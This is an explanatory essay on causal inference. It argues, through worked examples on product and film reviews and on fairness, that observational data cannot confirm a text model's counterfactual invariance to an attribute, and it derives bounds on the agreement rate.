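# Why observational data cannot verify that a text model is counterfactually invariant

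## Text models, attributes and the three levels of causal question

A text model is any program that reads a text and returns a label or a score. It is counterfactually invariant to an attribute of the text if its output would have been the same had that attribute been different, all else being equal. The attribute could be how a reviewer felt about a product, the gender of a person in the text, the genre of a film, or the hospital where a doctor wrote a clinical note. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) introduced this property of predictive models as a formal version of the common demand that changing something irrelevant in the input should not change the prediction.

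Observational data consist of texts, labels and attribute values as they arose, without any experiment. Such data cannot verify this property, however many texts there are. To see why, it helps to start with how people test for it in practice.

The usual method is a stress test, in which the tester changes the part of a text that should not matter and runs the model on both versions. In one example from Veitch and colleagues, a classifier predicts whether shoppers will find a product review helpful. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction, although a complaint can be as useful to a shopper as praise. Researchers now run similar tests on language models that grade other models' answers. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes tests that paraphrase an answer or alter its blank lines and indentation. A reliable grader should give both versions the same score. *The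 Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tests whether attaching an invented gender label to the author of each answer changes the verdict.

### What the auditor has and what is missing

X is the text, Z the attribute, Y the true label and f(X) the model's prediction. An auditor checking f usually has f itself, which they can run on any text, including new ones, and a corpus. For product reviews, the corpus would hold each text, its sentiment (or a star rating as a stand-in) and its helpfulness votes.

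X(z) denotes the text an author would have written had the attribute Z been z, with every unobserved influence on the author unchanged. The corpus contains only X(1) for a positive review (Z = 1) and only X(0) for a negative one, so the counterfactual text, which is the one for the other value of Z, is always missing. Feder, Keith and colleagues, in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, point out that nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same case, which is known as the fundamental problem of causal inference. Collecting more reviews does not solve this, because each new review also lacks its counterfactual text.

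The edited copy from the stress test can't be assumed to fill the gap, because sentiment can affect a review's length and detail as well as its adjectives. An editor who swaps one word produces "Bad shoes!", but the same customer, if disappointed, might have written three paragraphs about the stitching.

Editors also make changes that nobody requested. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) used the language model GPT-4o to rewrite film reviews so that only one attribute changed, and found that it corrected typos too. In one case, GPT-4o was asked to change only whether a misspelled review began with a vowel. It also corrected the spelling, and the review's score from a reward model (a model that rates texts as a proxy for human preferences) rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A further rewrite restored the opening vowel and the score stayed at −5.6, so the vowel did not cause the increase.

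Rewriting methods have improved since. Edits made by the method in *RewardExplainer* (2026) averaged above 9 out of 10 when rated by two language models, both for adding an attribute and for removing one. But such ratings cannot measure how close an edit is to the true counterfactual text, because that text does not exist. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of counterfactuals has no ground truth.

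Answering the auditor's question therefore requires knowledge of both the model and the process that writes the texts. The model f turns a text into a prediction, and anyone with access can run it on any text. The writing process turns a product, a mood and a person's habits into a text. The auditor sees its output once per review and cannot rerun it, so even perfect knowledge of f would not supply the missing X(z).

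### Structural causal models

Reasoning about the missing texts requires some description of the process that writes them. The standard one is a structural causal model, which *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) defines as a set of equations, one for each variable, together with a probability distribution over noise. For reviews, the equation for the text might be

X := g(Z, U)

where g is some function and U is the noise: everything else that shapes the text, such as the author's vocabulary, patience and experience with shoes. The symbol := gives the equation a direction. Changing the author's sentiment changes the text, whereas editing the text afterwards leaves the author's sentiment as it was.

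A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, so the equation above gives Z → X. The graph omits the function g and the distribution of the noise. Many structural causal models therefore share the same graph.

An intervention, written do(Z = z), replaces the equation for Z with the constant z and leaves the other equations and the noise distribution unchanged. It describes what would happen across a population if someone set the attribute from outside. A counterfactual concerns a particular case and keeps the noise from that case. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes this as the usual convention and notes that the change reaches only variables downstream of the intervention. "All else being equal" therefore means that the author's temperament stays fixed, while the length of the review may change if sentiment affects it.

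A small example shows the calculation. It adapts a model from Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, whose version concerns a medical treatment and recovery. Let Z be 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. Reduce the text to a single feature, with X = 1 for a long review and X = 0 for a short one. Two fair coin flips, V and U, supply the noise:

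Z := V

X := U if Z = 1, and X := 1 − U if Z = 0

U represents the author's temperament. Authors with U = 1 write long reviews when pleased and short ones when annoyed, while authors with U = 0 do the opposite. Suppose the corpus contains a short positive review, so Z = 1 and X = 0. What would its author have written if the sentiment had been negative?

1. Infer the noise. With Z = 1 the equation is X := U, and X is 0, so U must be 0. This author is brief in praise and long in complaint.
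2. Change the attribute. Replace the equation for Z with Z := 0 and keep U = 0.
3. Recompute. With Z = 0 the equation is X := 1 − U, which gives X = 1.

The author would have written a long review. In the notation above, X(1) = 0 and X(0) = 1. Textbooks call the three steps abduction, action and prediction.

Suppose also that f predicts "helpful" for every long review and "unhelpful" for every short one. Its output for this author would then have switched from "unhelpful" to "helpful", so f is not counterfactually invariant to sentiment if the texts arise in this way. The auditor could have looked up f and found the short positive review in the corpus, but the equation for X was an assumption, and the first and third steps depend on it. An unlimited corpus would not remove the need for assumptions. According to *CAFE* (2026), even exact knowledge of the observational distribution can leave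 an individual's counterfactual undetermined, because the graph, the equations or that individual's noise remains uncertain.

In this example the evidence determines U exactly, but more often it only changes the probabilities of U's possible values. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of a commuter choosing between two routes. On a bad traffic day, which has probability 1/2, both routes jam. On other days a route jams only if it has an accident, which has probability 1/2 for each route. Before setting out, the commuter has a 1/4 chance of finding a given route clear. If the commuter then hits a jam on one route, the probability of a bad traffic day rises to 2/3, and the probability that the other route would have been clear falls to 1/6. So even when the whole model is known, the answer to a counterfactual question can be a probability.

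### Seeing, doing and imagining

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. For product reviews, the questions might be as follows.

- Seeing (association): among the reviews in the corpus, does f predict "helpful" more often for positive reviews than for negative ones?
- Doing (intervention): if something made every customer's sentiment negative, how often would f predict "helpful"?
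- Imagining (counterfactual): this customer wrote a positive review and f predicted "unhelpful". Would f have predicted the same if this customer had been disappointed?

Counterfactual invariance belongs to the level of imagining, since it compares two texts from the same author under the same noise. The levels differ in which parts of the three-step calculation they need. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) explains that a question about seeing needs no change to the equations, and a question about doing needs no inference about the noise. A counterfactual generally needs both steps.

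Experiments help answer questions about doing, but not about imagining. A shop could send defective shoes to a random half of its customers and compare the two sets of reviews. But it could not return the customers who got defective shoes to their earlier state to see how they would have reviewed a good pair. Pearl makes the same point about drug trials, where nobody can rerun the trial on the treated patients to see how they would have fared untreated.

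The answers at the three levels can differ widely within one model. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet giving the drug to everyone would bring survival to 25%, and withholding it from everyone would bring it to 40%. The figures differ because doctors in this model mostly prescribe the drug to patients with a symptom that appears only in people with natural resistance to the disease, who tend to survive anyway. At the counterfactual level, only about 2% of the patients who went untreated and died would have lived had they taken the drug. Someone who knows the model's equations can calculate all of these figures, but the patient records alone give only the first pair. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from a lower level are almost never enough to answer every question at a higher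 one.

### Associations and blocked paths

An auditor with a corpus works at the level of seeing, where the basic tool is independence. The prediction f(X) is independent of Z if knowing Z does not change the probability of any prediction. It is conditionally independent of Z given other variables W if this holds within every group of reviews that share the same value of W. Both are properties of the data, so the auditor can test them. But associations in the corpus can arise without causation, so the auditor can't draw causal conclusions from these tests without knowing how the associations arose.

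Confounding is association that comes from an unobserved common cause. Veitch and colleagues suggest that people who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes, and that book buyers may also be more willing to mark reviews as helpful. In an invented example, half the reviews are of books, and 80% of those are positive and 80% are helpful. For clothes, both figures are 40%. Sentiment and helpfulness are independent within each product type. In the pooled corpus, 67% of positive reviews are helpful but only 50% of negative ones, although sentiment has no effect on helpfulness for any product. Conditioning on product type removes the association, but this is possible only if someone recorded the product type.

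A collider is a variable with two causes, and conditioning on it can create an association between causes that are otherwise unrelated. In film reviews, the genre and the reviewer's rating both affect the text, so the text is a collider. Veitch and colleagues suppose that the actor Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other genres. Among reviews that mention Sandler, genre would then predict the rating, even if the two are unrelated across all films.

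Selection, the choice of which cases enter the sample, produces the same kind of association. A corpus might include only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies attract that many but only excellent horror films do, horror films in the corpus will have better ratings than romantic comedies. Inclusion in the corpus is the collider, and the auditor has conditioned on it before the analysis begins.

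A causal graph makes it possible to work out these effects systematically. A path between two variables is any sequence of arrows that joins them, whichever way the arrows point, and association can travel along it unless something blocks it. The rule depends on the variables in the middle:

- In a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, the path is open, and conditioning on B blocks it.
- At a collider A → B ← C, the path is blocked, and conditioning on B, or on anything that B affects, can open it.

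One blocked point is enough to block a path. If W blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given W in every structural causal model with this graph, provided the noise terms are independent of one another. An unobserved common cause violates this condition unless the graph includes it. An open path allows an association but does not guarantee one, because effects can cancel out.

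An auditor can easily misapply these rules in two ways. In the example of long and short reviews, sentiment affected the prediction through length. An auditor who compared only reviews of equal length would block that path and find no difference between positive and negative reviews, although f would have given the same author a different prediction had the sentiment been different. In the film reviews, the text is a collider between genre and rating, and f(X) is an effect of the text. An auditor who looks only at reviews with a favourable prediction may therefore open a blocked path between genre and rating.

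Applying the rules requires already knowing the graph, which the corpus does not supply. If sentiment and helpfulness are associated, sentiment may affect helpfulness, helpfulness may affect sentiment, or something else may affect both. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* notes that passively observing the two variables cannot distinguish these cases without background knowledge or further assumptions. For reviews, that knowledge has to come from outside the corpus, for instance from knowing how people write reviews and when they vote on them.

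## Four things "invariant to an attribute" can mean

Researchers use "counterfactual invariance" for several properties, and a model can have one without another. Veitch and colleagues require the same prediction for every text and its counterfactual. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets a looser requirement for language models that answer prompts. If two prompts differ only in the race or gender they mention, the model's answers should show roughly the same mix of recommendations, assumptions and tone. An auditor has to know which property is at issue before working out what evidence could establish it.

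We can compare the properties using film reviews. Let Z be 1 if the film is a comedy and 0 if it is a romance, and let f label each review positive or negative. X(1) is the review a critic would have written if the film had been a comedy, and X(0) is the review the same critic would have written if it had been a romance.

### The definitions

Counterfactual invariance, as Veitch and colleagues define it, is the strongest of the three properties that concern a change of genre:

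f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) with probability one, for all values z and z'.

The two reviews may differ, for instance with one praising the jokes and the other the final kiss, as long as f gives both the same label. With only two genres, f meets the definition exactly when its agreement rate, the probability that f(X(0)) = f(X(1)), is 1.

Distributional invariance compares groups of reviews. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, define it relative to a set of variables W, which might record the newspaper and the year:

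P(f(X(z)) = y | W = w, Z = z) = P(f(X(z')) = y | W = w, Z = z)

for all z and z', and for almost all y and w. Take the comedy reviews that one newspaper published in one year. The left side gives the share of them that f labels positive. The right side gives the share that f would have labelled positive if the same critics had been writing about romances. The two shares must be equal, but the label of any single review may change.

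Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, use a similar definition but do not condition on the actual value of the attribute:

P(f(X(z)) = y | W = w) = P(f(X(z')) = y | W = w)

Quinzan and colleagues' definition coincides with Fawkes and Evans's when W includes the attribute, which Quinzan and colleagues allow. Otherwise it is weaker, because changes among the comedy reviews can offset changes among the romance reviews. Suppose half of all critics like only comedies, the other half like only romances, and each critic reviews only the genre they like. If every critic had to review a comedy, or every critic a romance, half of the reviews would be positive. Quinzan and colleagues' condition therefore holds when W is empty. Fawkes and Evans's condition fails, because every comedy review in the corpus is positive but would have been negative if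 the film had been a romance.

In both definitions, W describes each case as it actually was, before the imagined change. This matters when the attribute affects W. Suppose every critic writes 100 words more about a comedy than they would about a romance, and W is the length of the review. The definitions compare a 500-word review of a comedy with the 400-word review that the same critic would have written about a romance. If someone instead set the genre first and then picked out the 500-word reviews, the two sets of reviews would come from different people, and the critics who reviewed comedies would be naturally terser. A prediction that depended only on how wordy a critic is would differ between the two sets, although changing the genre would not change it for any critic. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives an algebraic version of this example to separate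 effects on a person from comparisons between people.

Interventional invariance concerns the whole population:

P(f(X) = y | do(Z = z)) = P(f(X) = y | do(Z = z'))

If someone could make every film a comedy, f would label the same share of reviews positive as if every film were a romance. Quinzan and colleagues note that their definition reduces to this one when W is empty.

Independence of f(X) and Z involves only the reviews that critics actually wrote:

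P(f(X) = y | Z = z) = P(f(X) = y | Z = z')

In the corpus, f labels the same share of comedy reviews and romance reviews positive.

### Which property implies which

Counterfactual invariance implies distributional invariance for every choice of W. If f(X(z)) and f(X(z')) agree with probability one in the whole population, they also agree with probability one within any group that has positive probability. Quantities that agree with probability one have the same distribution, so the distributional condition holds.

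Distributional invariance in turn implies interventional invariance. The shares of positive predictions under do(Z = 1) and do(Z = 0) are both averages over the same groups, weighted by group size, where each group is defined by a value of W and an actual genre. Distributional invariance makes the two shares equal within every group, so the averages are equal too.

The converse, that distributional invariance implies counterfactual invariance, depends on what W contains. Fawkes and Evans prove that it holds if W includes f(X), the prediction for the review that the critic actually wrote.

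1. Take the comedy reviews that f labels positive. These films are comedies, so X(1) is the actual review and f(X(1)) is positive in every case.
2. Distributional invariance requires f(X(0)) to have the same distribution within this group. Since f(X(1)) is always positive here, f(X(0)) must be positive with probability one.
3. The same reasoning applies to the comedy reviews that f labels negative, and to both kinds of romance review. Every review belongs to one of these four groups, so f(X(0)) and f(X(1)) agree with probability one in the whole population.

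Including the prediction in W prevents changes from offsetting one another. If some positive reviews in a group became negative, only a change from negative to positive could restore the balance, and the group contains no negative reviews.

### Counterfactual fairness is the same property

Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness four years before Veitch and colleagues defined counterfactual invariance. A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have had the same distribution had a protected attribute of that person, such as race, been different. For a text model, the condition reads:

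P(f(X(z)) = y | X = x, Z = z) = P(f(X(z')) = y | X = x, Z = z)

This is distributional invariance with the text itself as W. Fawkes and Evans conclude that it is equivalent to the definition of Veitch and colleagues, although it looks weaker because it compares distributions. The three-step argument applies because f always gives the same text the same label, so fixing the text also fixes the prediction.

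Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version, in which the two predictions must be equal with probability one. They noted that the two versions are equivalent for a deterministic predictor. A model with random output can satisfy the weaker version but fail the stricter one, since two separate draws can differ even when their distributions match.

They also discussed an older proposal that conditions on the prediction as well as on the person's attributes. They thought it was better suited to assessing an existing decision process than to designing a new one, because a designer has no predictions yet to condition on. An auditor with a finished text model already has its predictions, and conditioning on the text fixes the prediction anyway.

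### Every prediction flips and the totals stay the same

Distributional invariance guarantees much less if W leaves out the prediction. Fawkes and Evans show this with two independent fair coin flips, Z and U, and the equation

f(X) := Z ⊕ U

The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and gives 0 otherwise. In terms of film reviews, U is the critic's taste. Half of the critics (U = 0) write warmly about comedies and coolly about romances, and the other half (U = 1) do the reverse. The model f detects warmth and labels warm reviews positive. Unlike the critics who choose their own films, these critics review whichever genre they happen to get, so the corpus contains four equally common kinds of review:

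| Critic's taste | Actual genre | Prediction | Prediction if the genre had been different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes comedies | Comedy | Positive | Negative |
| Likes comedies | Romance | Negative | Positive |
| Likes romances | Comedy | Negative | Positive |
| Likes romances | Romance | Positive | Negative |

Half of the comedy reviews and half of the romance reviews are positive, so the prediction is independent of genre. Half would still be positive if every film were a comedy or if every film were a romance, so interventional invariance holds. Among the reviews that are actually of comedies, half are positive, and half would have been positive if the films had been romances. Distributional invariance therefore holds when W is empty or records something unrelated to both coin flips, such as the day of the week. But the last two columns of the table differ in every row, so the agreement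 rate is 0, the lowest possible, and counterfactual invariance fails.

A more informative W, such as one that records the critic's taste, would reveal the problem. Among critics who like comedies, every comedy review is positive, but none would have been if the film had been a romance, so distributional invariance fails. It also fails if W is the prediction. A claim of distributional invariance therefore means little without a definition of W.

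The example works because a pair of distributions doesn't determine how the individual cases match up. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) describes a counterfactual model as a choice of coupling, meaning a joint distribution that links the outcomes of the same individual under different interventions. In one of the paper's examples, two models of a drug trial give the same distribution of health at every dose. In one model, a patient who does better than average on a dose of 4 would also do better than average on a dose of 6, while in the other the same patient would do worse than average. A randomised trial cannot distinguish the two models, because each patient receives only one dose. For critics, interventional invariance makes the share of positive predictions the same under each genre, but the coupling determines whether the same critics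 receive them under both.

### Independence when genre and prediction share a cause

None of the first three properties implies independence in the corpus, and independence implies none of them. The reason is confounding. For films that are actually comedies, the actual review is X(1), and therefore

P(f(X) = y | Z = 1) = P(f(X(1)) = y | Z = 1)

The right side concerns only the critics who reviewed comedies, whereas interventional invariance involves P(f(X(1)) = y) for all critics. If chance alone decides who reviews what, the critics who reviewed comedies resemble the rest and the two quantities are equal. Independence and interventional invariance are then equivalent, as they are in the exclusive-or example. Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that distributional invariance given W is equivalent to independence given W if W accounts for all of the confounding.

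If something affects both the choice of film and the tone of the review, a model can have one of the two properties without the other. Consider two newspapers that publish equally many reviews. At the first, 80% of the films are comedies and 80% of the reviews are warm, whatever the genre. At the second, both figures are 20%. Genre has no effect on the warmth of any review, so a model that detects warmth is counterfactually invariant and therefore interventionally invariant. But 80% of the comedy reviews come from the first newspaper, so 68% of comedy reviews are warm (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 32% of romance reviews. An auditor who saw only these percentages could wrongly conclude that the model responds to genre.

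The opposite error, missing a real effect, is also possible. Suppose comedies do make critics warmer, but the newspaper that covers most of the comedies employs harsher critics. If the two influences are equally strong, they cancel out and the corpus shows no association. Making every film a comedy would still raise the share of positive predictions, because it would make critics warmer without changing each newspaper's staff.

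Veitch and colleagues mention that predictions can also be independent of an attribute that affects them if the corpus lacks some of the attribute's values. For example, if a corpus contains reviews of comedies and romances but not of horror films, the predictions could be independent of genre in that corpus and still change for horror films.

### Where the properties sit on Pearl's levels

Independence belongs to the level of seeing, because we can determine whether it holds from a large enough corpus. Interventional invariance belongs to the level of doing, because an experimenter could test it by assigning films to critics at random and comparing the shares of positive predictions.

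Counterfactual invariance belongs to the level of imagining, but the coin-toss experiment can still refute it. If the share of positive predictions differs between the genres, changing the genre must change some predictions. Equal shares generally cannot confirm invariance, because the shares can be equal even when every prediction flips. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, make the general point that experiments alone do not determine the joint distribution of an outcome under two different treatments. That requires a further assumption, such as monotonicity, which for reviews could mean that changing a romance into a comedy never turns a positive prediction negative.

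The level of Pearl's causal hierarchy to which distributional invariance belongs depends partly on convention. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, sort causal quantities by the kind of distribution they require. A quantity belongs to the level of doing if it depends only on the separate distributions of the outcome under each treatment, even within a group that actually received one of them, and to the level of imagining if it depends on the joint distribution of the same individual's outcomes under different treatments. By this rule, distributional invariance belongs to doing when W is, for example, the newspaper. Pearl's convention puts it at the level of imagining, because the condition combines an actual comedy with a hypothetical romance. Wu and Wang point out that the choice of convention does not change what anyone can learn from data.

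An experiment can test distributional invariance in some cases. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, describe experiments that record what a person would naturally have chosen and then randomise what happens. Each critic would first name the film they want to review, and a coin toss would then decide whether they get a comedy or a romance. Among the critics who wanted a comedy, the experimenter could then compare the share of positive predictions for those who reviewed a comedy with the share for those who reviewed a romance. Shpitser and Pearl had used a quantity of this kind, the deaths among treated patients that withholding the treatment would have prevented, as an example of what no experiment can reveal.

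This design stops working once W includes the prediction for the review that the critic would have written about a film they chose themselves. The experimenter would then need two reviews from the same critic in the same state. Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that a person can go through a causal process only once, because the first time may change them. A patient can develop tolerance to a drug, and a critic who has just reviewed a comedy may approach a romance differently. With the prediction in W, distributional invariance is equivalent to counterfactual invariance, which is at the level of imagining under both conventions.

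### What stress tests, fairness rules and robustness claims need

A stress test uses individual pairs of texts, so it is meant to check counterfactual invariance. Veitch and colleagues treat the two versions in each pair as examples of X(z) and X(z').

Even if every edited copy were the true counterfactual text, the result would depend on what the tester counts. Suppose a tester has the true counterfactual versions of 1,000 reviews from the exclusive-or example. The model predicts positive for about 500 of the originals and about 500 of the counterfactual versions. Comparing these totals reveals no problem, even though all 1,000 predictions changed. A stress test that reports only average scores for two versions of a dataset therefore provides evidence about group shares, not counterfactual invariance.

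Which meaning suits a fairness rule depends on whether the rule protects individuals or groups. Suppose a model screens job applications and follows the exclusive-or pattern, with gender in place of genre. It accepts half of the women and half of the men, so it satisfies demographic parity, which corresponds to independence. It also satisfies what Wu and Wang call counterfactual parity, which despite its name is interventional invariance, because the acceptance rate would be one half whether all applicants were women or all were men. But every rejected applicant would have been accepted if their gender had been different. A rule meant to protect individuals therefore has to require counterfactual fairness. De Lara writes that fairness towards the individual is the only kind with a legal basis in France.

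Hiding the attribute from the model does not achieve this. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that predicts accidents from whether a customer drives a red car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that used only the car would charge that group more, even though it never looks at race. In a linear version of the example, a prediction based on both the car and race is counterfactually fair, because it can subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race, leaving the part that comes from aggression. Text models are usually like the insurer that sees only the car, because they receive the text without a separate record of the attribute.

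Someone also has to decide when the attribute should be irrelevant. Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender and labelled each pair by whether the difference affects what a correct answer must contain. They trained their model to respond consistently only on the pairs where the difference has no such effect.

A robustness claim can require much less than counterfactual invariance. A common one is that a model's error rate will stay the same when the association between the attribute and the label changes. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) studies this claim for a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The disease and the patient's sex both affect the image, just as a reviewer's rating and the film's genre both affect the text of a review. Makar and D'Amour prove that the error rate stays the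 same if the prediction is independent of sex among patients with pneumonia and among those without it. This is a conditional independence, f(X) independent of Z given Y, so it belongs to the level of seeing.

The proof is short. Let R(z, y) be the error rate among patients with sex z and disease status y. The overall error rate is

Σ_y P(Y = y) × [P(Z = 0 | Y = y) × R(0, y) + P(Z = 1 | Y = y) × R(1, y)]

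The conditional independence makes R(0, y) equal to R(1, y). The two weights in the brackets add up to one, so the share of women among the sick or the healthy no longer matters.

Suppose 30% of patients have pneumonia, and the model misses 10% of the sick and raises a false alarm for 5% of the healthy, regardless of sex. Its overall error rate is 6.5% whether women make up 20% or 80% of the sick. If it instead missed 5% of sick men and 15% of sick women, increasing women's share of the sick from 20% to 80% would raise the overall error rate from 5.6% to 7.4%.

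The model in the first case need not be counterfactually invariant. If everyone's sex were different, it might miss pneumonia in a different 10% of sick patients, and its overall error rate would still be 6.5%. Plain independence of the prediction and sex does not guarantee a constant error rate, and Makar and D'Amour show that the two conflict.

Veitch and colleagues start from counterfactual invariance but prove a different kind of guarantee. Under certain causal structures, including the one in the X-ray example, the counterfactually invariant model that does best on the training data remains the best of the counterfactually invariant models after the association shifts. Both results assume that the label stays as common as before and that the process that produces the inputs does not change. If the hospital bought a new scanner, the images could change, and neither result would apply.

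## Two processes with the same data and opposite answers

In the exclusive-or example, a change of genre would reverse every prediction, yet f labels the same share of comedies and romances positive. An auditor could not detect this from a corpus of any size, because another process, in which genre changes no prediction, can produce exactly the same corpus. Fawkes and Evans show this in a very simple setting, with two values of the attribute, two possible predictions and no confounding. Chance alone decides who reviews which film, which makes the auditor's task easier.

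### Four types of critic

Hold everything about a critic constant except the genre of the film. That settles both reviews the critic could write, X(0) for a romance and X(1) for a comedy, and therefore both predictions. Each prediction is either 0 (negative) or 1 (positive), which leaves four types of critic:

| Type | f(X(0)), film is a romance | f(X(1)), film is a comedy | Share of critics |
|---|---|---|---|
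| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | n |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | a |
| Follows Z | 0 | 1 | c |
| Opposes Z | 1 | 0 | r |

The letters stand for never positive, always positive, positive only for comedies and positive only for romances. A structural causal model could also describe the critics' vocabulary, moods and deadlines. But two critics of the same type get the same pair of predictions, so the agreement rate depends only on the four shares and equals a + n.

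The method comes from *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 1994), and *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim, 2021) extended it to any causal graph whose observed variables are discrete. Balke and Pearl illustrate the problem with two party guests. Bob attends 90% of the parties that Ann attends and misses 90% of those she misses. Tonight both are absent. Two explanations fit the same attendance record but give different probabilities that Bob would have come tonight if Ann had. If Bob misses some of Ann's parties because he is ill or busy, the probability is about 90%. If he misses them only because he is sometimes angry with Ann and then does the opposite of whatever she does, the probability is 100%, because he would have come tonight if he were angry, so he must not be.

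### One share stays free

Let q₁ be the share of comedy reviews that f labels positive and q₀ the share of romance reviews. A comedy review gets a positive label if its critic is of the type "always 1" or "follows Z". A romance review gets one if its critic is of the type "always 1" or "opposes Z". Since there is no confounding, the four types are equally common among the critics of both genres, and so

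q₁ = a + c

q₀ = a + r

1 = n + a + c + r

An unlimited corpus would reveal q₁ and q₀ exactly. That still leaves three equations for four unknown shares. Choosing a value for a determines the other three:

c = q₁ − a

r = q₀ − a

n = 1 − q₀ − q₁ + a

The agreement rate is then

a + n = 1 − q₀ − q₁ + 2a

Given the corpus, the only constraint on a is that none of the shares a, c, r and n can be negative. Because c and r cannot be negative, a is at most the smaller of q₀ and q₁. Because n and a cannot be negative, a is at least the larger of q₀ + q₁ − 1 and 0.

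At the largest possible value of a, the agreement rate is 1 − |q₁ − q₀|, so it can reach 1 only if q₁ = q₀. If f labels 60% of comedy reviews and 50% of romance reviews positive, genre changes the prediction for at least 10% of critics, and the auditor can conclude that f is not counterfactually invariant.

Now suppose both rates equal q. The agreement rate is then 1 − 2q + 2a, and its range follows in three steps.

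1. The largest possible a is q, which gives an agreement rate of 1. No critic then follows or opposes Z, so f is counterfactually invariant.
2. If q is at most 1/2, the smallest possible a is 0, which gives an agreement rate of 1 − 2q.
3. If q is more than 1/2, the smallest possible a is 2q − 1, which gives an agreement rate of 2q − 1.

Steps 2 and 3 both give |1 − 2q|, so the agreement rate lies between |1 − 2q| and 1, and every value in between is possible. Any permitted a gives four valid shares. We can construct a process with those shares by drawing each critic's type at random with those probabilities, then tossing a coin for the genre. Each such process produces the observed rates, but only the one with a = q makes f counterfactually invariant.

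In *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem*, Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022) derive the same family of processes. "Counterfactual influence" is their term for the share of cases in which changing the cause would flip the outcome, which here is 1 minus the agreement rate. They also point out that the processes match under every intervention as well as in the observed data.

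### The same hundred reviews

In an example with 100 critics, 50 review a comedy and 50 review a romance, with each type of critic split evenly between the genres. The table compares a steady process, in which genre never changes a prediction, with a switching process, in which genre changes as many predictions as the data allow.

| | Steady, q = 0.5 | Switching, q = 0.5 | Steady, q = 0.9 | Switching, q = 0.9 |
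|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics of type "always 1" | 50 | 0 | 90 | 80 |
| Critics of type "always 0" | 50 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Critics of type "follows Z" | 0 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Critics of type "opposes Z" | 0 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Positive labels among 50 comedy reviews | 25 | 25 | 45 | 45 |
| Positive labels among 50 romance reviews | 25 | 25 | 45 | 45 |
| Agreement rate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 80% |

In the last column, 40 of the 50 comedy critics are of the type "always 1", 5 follow Z and 5 oppose it. The "always 1" critics and those who follow Z give the 45 positive labels. Among the romance critics, the 40 "always 1" critics and the 5 who oppose Z give the positive labels, so the total is again 45.

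Exchanging pairs of critics turns the steady process into the switching one. Each exchange replaces one critic who is always positive and one who is always negative with one who follows Z and one who opposes it. In both the old pair and the new one, exactly one critic would be positive about a comedy and exactly one about a romance, so the rates do not change, but two more predictions now depend on genre. When q is 0.5, this exchange can happen 50 times, until no steady critics remain. Stopping after 20 exchanges would leave an agreement rate of 60%. When q is 0.9, the steady process has only 10 critics who are always negative, so only 10 exchanges are possible and the agreement rate cannot fall below 80%.

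The same ambiguity arises wherever each person can receive only one of two treatments. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) describes a company that shows two versions of a product to random groups of users and finds that half of each group click. The change may affect nobody, or it may cause half of the users to click and stop the other half from clicking. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2021) describes a hypothetical drug trial in which 90% of the patients who take the drug survive, as do 90% of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. A health ministry that counts only survivors might not care which is true, but if the drug also relieved pain, a patient deciding whether to take it would care a great deal.

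The figure of 80% also follows from Kallus's general bound. The share of people whom a change harms can be as large as the share who do well without the change or the share who do badly with it, whichever is smaller. When the rates are equal, these shares are q and 1 − q. Equal rates also mean that the change helps as many people as it harms, so it affects at most twice the smaller share. For q = 0.9, it affects at most 20% of people and leaves at least 80% unaffected.

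### Independence gives no bound, but lopsided predictions do

An auditor who knows only that the prediction is independent of genre cannot tell how low the agreement rate might be. Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that no set of independences implies any bound on it. They start from the case q = 0.5, in which the agreement rate can be anything from 0 to 1. They then add any other variables the auditor might have recorded, such as the newspaper or the day of the week, each generated independently of everything else. Every testable independence among these variables now holds, including that of the prediction and genre. The agreement rate can still be anything from 0 to 1, so passing more independence tests would not narrow the range.

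The bound of 80% for q = 0.9 is consistent with this because it also uses the observed rate. If f labels nearly every review positive, few reviews could change label. At q = 0.99, the agreement rate is at least 98%.

A high agreement rate is weak evidence of fairness when the harmful decision is rare, because the predictions that could change may be the ones that matter. In the switching process with q = 0.9, f labels ten reviews negative, and all ten would have been positive if the film had been of the other genre. The same is possible for any lopsided model, since at the lowest permitted agreement rate no critic gets the rarer label for both genres. Suppose a content filter blocks 1% of posts in each of two dialects. Its agreement rate is at least 98%, but every blocked post might have got through if its author had written in the other dialect.

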